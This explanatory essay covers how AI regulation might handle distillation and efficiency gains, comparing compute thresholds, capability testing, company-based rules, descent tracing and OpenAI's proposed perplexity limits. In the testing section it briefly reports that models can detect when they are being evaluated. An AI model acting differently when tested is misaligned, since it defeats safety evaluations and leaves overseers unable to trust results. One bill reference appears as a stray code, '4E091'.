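Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch's index with about an eleventh of the training compute. If Epoch's compute estimates are right, the EU presumes that GPT-5 poses systemic risk but does not presume the same of Kimi K2.5, whose weights anyone can download. Neither model would reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law.

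Anthropic has said that most of its models took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and often "considerably less", even when post-training is included. backslashN (2026) pointed this out on LessWrong in December, in *backslashN's Shortform*, and called it bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement covered only most of the Claude models released this year, and that the largest may well have used more.

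Both readings can be right. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California's law, but duties that apply to each new frontier model would not cover the smaller Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art. Supporters presented the threshold as a description of the frontier in 2025, but only some of the most advanced models now seem to exceed it.

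The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that developers' shift towards longer reasoning, which uses more compute when a model runs, could also undermine rules based on training compute. For example, the small model that Zhang and colleagues tested solved far more problems when it had 16 attempts at each, with no change in its training compute.

These objections rule out training compute as the only legal test of whether a model is dangerous. They are weaker against using it as a first filter, provided that regulators can also act on models below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can.

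### Lowering the threshold over time

A legislature could offset efficiency gains by lowering the threshold on a schedule. The EU's law allows the Commission to change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and lists better algorithms and hardware as reasons to do so. California's Department of Technology may advise the legislature on changing which companies the state's law covers, according to an Assembly analysis.

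The difficulty is how far the number would have to fall to reach distilled models.

| Threshold | Approximate cost of computing | Examples it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | $210 million | A trillion-parameter model that uses every parameter, trained on 20 trillion tokens |
| 10²⁵ | $21 million | GPT-5, by Epoch's estimate |
| 10²⁴ | $2.1 million | Kimi K2.5; the 30-billion-parameter student |
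| 10²² | $21,000 | A 7-billion-parameter student trained on a trillion tokens |

A legal threshold of 10²² operations would cover many university projects and start-ups, most of them harmless. Regulators would have to either examine them all or ignore most of what they received.

There is also disagreement about whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. A rule meant to find the newest abilities should raise the threshold as the largest training runs grow, while a rule meant to contain one dangerous ability should lower it as that ability takes less compute to achieve. One threshold therefore can't serve both purposes for long. 4E091 took the first approach, exempting closed models once open ones had overtaken them. That makes sense for an export control, which cannot withhold what is already public, but it would be a poor way to decide which models need a biological safety test.

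### Testing for dangerous abilities

Capability tests don't depend on how a developer made the model. If a distilled model with 30 billion parameters can help someone break into a power company, a good hacking test should reveal it, whether the model learned the skill from a teacher model or from web text.

California may rely more on testing in future. Recommendations released on 18 November include independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state has already enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models.

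Distillation makes this approach expensive because it multiplies the number of models to test. If a thorough examination cost an illustrative $100,000, it would cost more than training the 7-billion-parameter student. A regulator would need a cheaper way to decide which models to examine, and selecting them by training compute would probably miss the students that cause concern.

A test also gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone may later add an adapter, give it more attempts or connect it to a search engine. Testers therefore need to try fine-tuning a model before concluding that it is safe. Models can also detect when they are being tested, and OpenAI's chief scientist expects this to increase.

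### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should apply to the companies doing the most advanced work, using a threshold such as their spending on AI research. A company that met the threshold would have to manage the risks of everything it built, so it couldn't avoid the rules by making a model slightly smaller.

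The $500 million revenue tests in California and New York help only partly, because they apply only to developers that have already trained a model above 10²⁶ operations. New York's original law instead covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and $100 million in total, according to Cooley. California's November recommendations would extend baseline standards to all AI companies.

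*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of companies to cover as one of the main design decisions in implementing SB 53. Leading developers distil their own models into cheaper versions, and a rule that applied to companies would cover both the original and the distilled models. It would also cover internal experiments that a developer never sells.

Rules that apply to companies based on their revenue or research budget would do little about distillation by outsiders. A small firm that buys a few million answers through a proxy service, or a volunteer who distils an open-weight model at home, may have little of either. Many of the companies that American officials accuse of distillation are in China, where a Californian regulator would have trouble enforcing such rules. The rules are therefore better suited to in-house distillation than to proliferation.

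### Tracing a model's descent

A law could instead give every model derived from a regulated model the same legal status as the original. New York's deleted clause did this for models made by expensive distillation, and the Senate's draft defence budget bill would do it for derivatives of certain Chinese models.

Quantized copies are the easiest to trace to their original model. Rounding changes each parameter only slightly, so an investigator with both files could compare them and see that one came from the other. An adapter is also fairly easy to trace because it is useless without its base model. In both cases, the investigator needs access to the weights.

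A distilled student may share no parameters with its teacher, so an investigator has to look for traces in its answers, such as a slight preference for words that the teacher's developer secretly favoured. In the earlier example, 40,000 word choices were enough to detect a one-percentage-point excess of these words. If each further generation of distillation halved the excess, the same confidence would require 160,000 choices for that student's own student and 640,000 for the next generation.

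A student model can learn from several teacher models, and from web pages that already contain chatbot answers. If learning anything from a regulated model triggered the full legal duties, nearly every new model might be covered. A law would need to set a minimum amount of deliberate copying, which investigators would usually have to establish from purchase records and training logs. Descent from a regulated model is therefore a useful basis for punishing a company after an investigation, but a weak one for deciding in advance which models to test.

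### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI has proposed measuring the result of training instead of the computation used. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), suggested that developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Pachocki called for "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

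On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with proof of adequate safeguards before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, according to Faisal (2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

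Perplexity follows directly from the loss used in training:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures perplexity on internal code that it keeps out of training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code (a perplexity of 2.7), and models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76 (a perplexity of 2.1). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

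The main advantage of a limit based on perplexity over one based on training compute is that it still applies when training becomes more efficient. A developer that learns to reach the same loss with a tenth of the operations would still reach the limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR who considered perplexity much better than compute for this reason.

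#### Comparing one developer with another

*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) objects that perplexity per token is hard to compare between companies, because Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its figure. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 100 on a passage, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130. Their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.77, so only the second would seem to be near the point at which OpenAI's models began solving open problems.

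Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but each company would still be testing on its own private code, some of which may be easier to predict. A common test text would help, but every developer would have to keep it out of their training data.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. He argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game and push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

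His figures support the first objection. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on the capability index he used. OpenAI's own graph shows the same problem over a longer period, with Mowshowitz finding little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He or she used 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. A fitted line predicted each model's score on Epoch's capability index from its release date and its base model's perplexity, adjusted for differences in tokens. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models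 improved by 13.3 points a year. A limit would therefore cut the rate of progress by about half at most, with a margin of error from a quarter to two thirds.

That estimate may not apply to closed models, and it describes a period in which developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would put more money into reinforcement learning, and the remaining progress could speed up. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path".

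Developers could also game a measure based on perplexity. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, because it assigns zero probability to some of the tokens, but it could still be extremely capable. An inspector would notice this but might miss a smaller deliberate weakness, so outside inspection matters at least as much as the choice of measure. Kaplan's post raised the idea of placing evaluators inside AI companies, while The Rupture Brief found no mention of outside checks in either of OpenAI's essays.

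#### What compression does to perplexity

Quantization makes a model worse at predicting text, so a compressed copy could pass a limit on text prediction that the original failed. For example, Brown and colleagues' 1.15-bit copy of Qwen2-1.5B became noticeably worse at predicting web text but lost little on MMLU. To close this loophole, which limits on training compute don't have, regulators would have to apply the limit to the uncompressed model and give every copy the same status.

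A perplexity limit would cover a student model that learned general language from a strong teacher, if the student became good enough at predicting text, but it would miss distillation done after pretraining. For example, DeepSeek's two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models started from the same Qwen base, so they have the same base perplexity, but the one trained on R1's solutions is far better at competition mathematics.
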